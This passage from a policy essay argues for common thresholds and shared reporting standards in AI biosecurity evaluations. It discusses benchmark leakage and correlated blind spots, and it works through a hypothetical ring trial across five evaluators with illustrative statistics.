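Without a common threshold, companies' policies can require different responses to similar evidence, as happened in cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a long simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six. OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards, while Anthropic's had no threshold for cybersecurity and required nothing. Anthropic chose to give selected companies and government agencies access first. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls this an ad hoc success that happened only because one company acted responsibly. A common threshold, if included in both policies, would have required both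 companies to act on the same evidence, whatever each preferred.

### What could go wrong with common methods

Shared questions are more likely to leak. If ten organisations hold the same set and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 40%. Developers might also train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would raise the scores every evaluator reports. The cross-check described above avoids most of this, because evaluators share a specification and keep their questions private. Where evaluators share questions, they can hold some back and replace the rest regularly. Replacing questions costs money every year, so a benchmark with funding only for its construction will soon be compromised.

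A common method can also lead every evaluator to miss the same risk. SecureBio builds evaluations for the European and American governments, created a test that two leading developers use, helped to write STREAM and advises the NTI group. If its researchers overlooked a way AI helps attackers, several governments and companies could overlook it too, and their agreement would wrongly look like independent confirmation.

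It would be best for evaluators to share terms, report fields and rules for comparison while keeping their test methods varied. One evaluator might use written questions, another simulated laboratory work, and a third an experiment with people, but all would use the same fields to describe the systems they tested, the attackers they considered and their uncertainty. If two of them find little risk and the third finds a lot, readers can trace the reason for the difference. Sharing the tests themselves would create a danger that funders could reduce by always paying for a second team that uses a different method.

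Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because companies protect trade secrets, governments protect intelligence about attackers, and both have reason to fear that discussing weaknesses will teach someone to exploit them. But many disagreements come from settings that reveal nothing hazardous, such as the reasoning effort or whether the filters were on. For more sensitive information, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes different levels of disclosure, and close allies can share more in private, as the joint test of o1 showed. These measures would still not let Chinese and American evaluators compare their most sensitive results. For example, OpenAI's exercise with two pandemic scientists produced evidence that an international group working only from public information could not examine.

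The remaining worry is that an early standard would preserve a weak method. For example, the Chinese framework *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a biological "yellow line" that combines experts' score of 60.5% on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, a provisional 80% on a reasoning task, and refusal rates of at least 80% on two further sets. These figures are clearer than anything in the American companies' policies, and another evaluator could check them. If the line had become an international standard, evaluators might still be reporting against it, despite two weaknesses. Most of the models tested were already past it in July 2025, so a regulator can't use it to decide which of them most needs attention. It also mixes ability with safeguards, so a developer could change a model's position by adjusting a filter.

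Standards for describing a test go out of date more slowly than the tests themselves. Reports will still need to name the model version and the budget when other tests replace multiple-choice questions. Shared tests and thresholds should carry a version number and an expiry date, and evaluators should retire a test once the leading models all score near the top. Waiting for mature methods is also risky, because developers are already making release decisions with the methods they have. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that his group anticipates "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio" within the next year, though he may be wrong about the date.

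### A ring trial

Testing laboratories have long used ring trials to find out how far their results agree. A coordinator sends the same sample to several laboratories, which measure it separately, and then compares the results. AI evaluators could do the same with a model.

Suppose five evaluators, A to E, take part in a trial. The coordinator chooses a model with public weights, so that each evaluator can run a copy on its own machines and use a hash to confirm that the copies are identical. This also means that no developer sees the questions or changes the model during the trial. Specialists write 120 new questions about failed laboratory work with harmless organisms, which keeps hazardous material out of the trial and makes it easier for evaluators from different countries to join. The NTI group couldn't run this trial, because it doesn't conduct evaluations or exchange unpublished questions,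 but its rules allow it to outline a study that other organisations carry out.

Each evaluator gets a separate set of practice questions and submits its prompts, settings and marking rules before it sees the 120. It then runs the test by its own method. Afterwards, the coordinator removes the differences one at a time. A single panel marks all the answers again. The evaluators repeat the test with the largest computing budget that any of them used, and finally with the same prompts and settings as well. The results might look like this:

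| Conditions | Correct answers out of 120 (A, B, C, D, E) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator's own method | 58, 70, 78, 88, 96 | 15 questions |
| Same answers, marked by one panel | 64, 71, 77, 84, 89 | 10 |
| One panel and the largest budget | 84, 86, 87, 90, 93 | 3.5 |
| One panel, largest budget, same prompts and settings | 86, 89, 87, 92, 86 | 2.5 |

The coordinator needs to know how much spread to expect from chance. Suppose repeated runs show that the model always gets 70 of the questions right, always gets 14 wrong, and gets each of the other 36 right half the time. Its average is 88, and the standard deviation from chance alone is √(36 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3 questions. The spread in the last two rows is close to that, so the evaluators' prompts made little difference. Differences in marking and computing budget explain nearly all of the original disagreement. The larger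 budget also raised the average from 77 to 88, so some evaluators had been underestimating the model.

In the first row, A and E put the same questions to the same model. By the usual formula, A would publish a score of 48% with a 95% interval of 39% to 57%, and E would publish 80% with an interval of 73% to 87%. The intervals don't overlap. Each accounts for chance in which questions the specialists wrote but not for the evaluator's choice of method, which mattered more in this trial, so someone who read only one report would underestimate the uncertainty. After a few such trials, evaluators could add a realistic allowance for method to the uncertainty they report.

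Five evaluators are too few to estimate that allowance precisely, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the one observed. The order of the steps also matters, because marking might have explained less of the spread if the coordinator had equalised the budgets first. Five organisations have now seen the questions, so the coordinator should replace them before the next round.

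The trial can't show whether a result of 88 out of 120 means that the model helps people do laboratory work. All five evaluators might agree closely on the model's written advice even if beginners can't follow it. To check for that shared mistake, the coordinator could add an uplift study that uses some of the same harmless laboratory work, and see whether the model helps people solve the problems on which it scored well.
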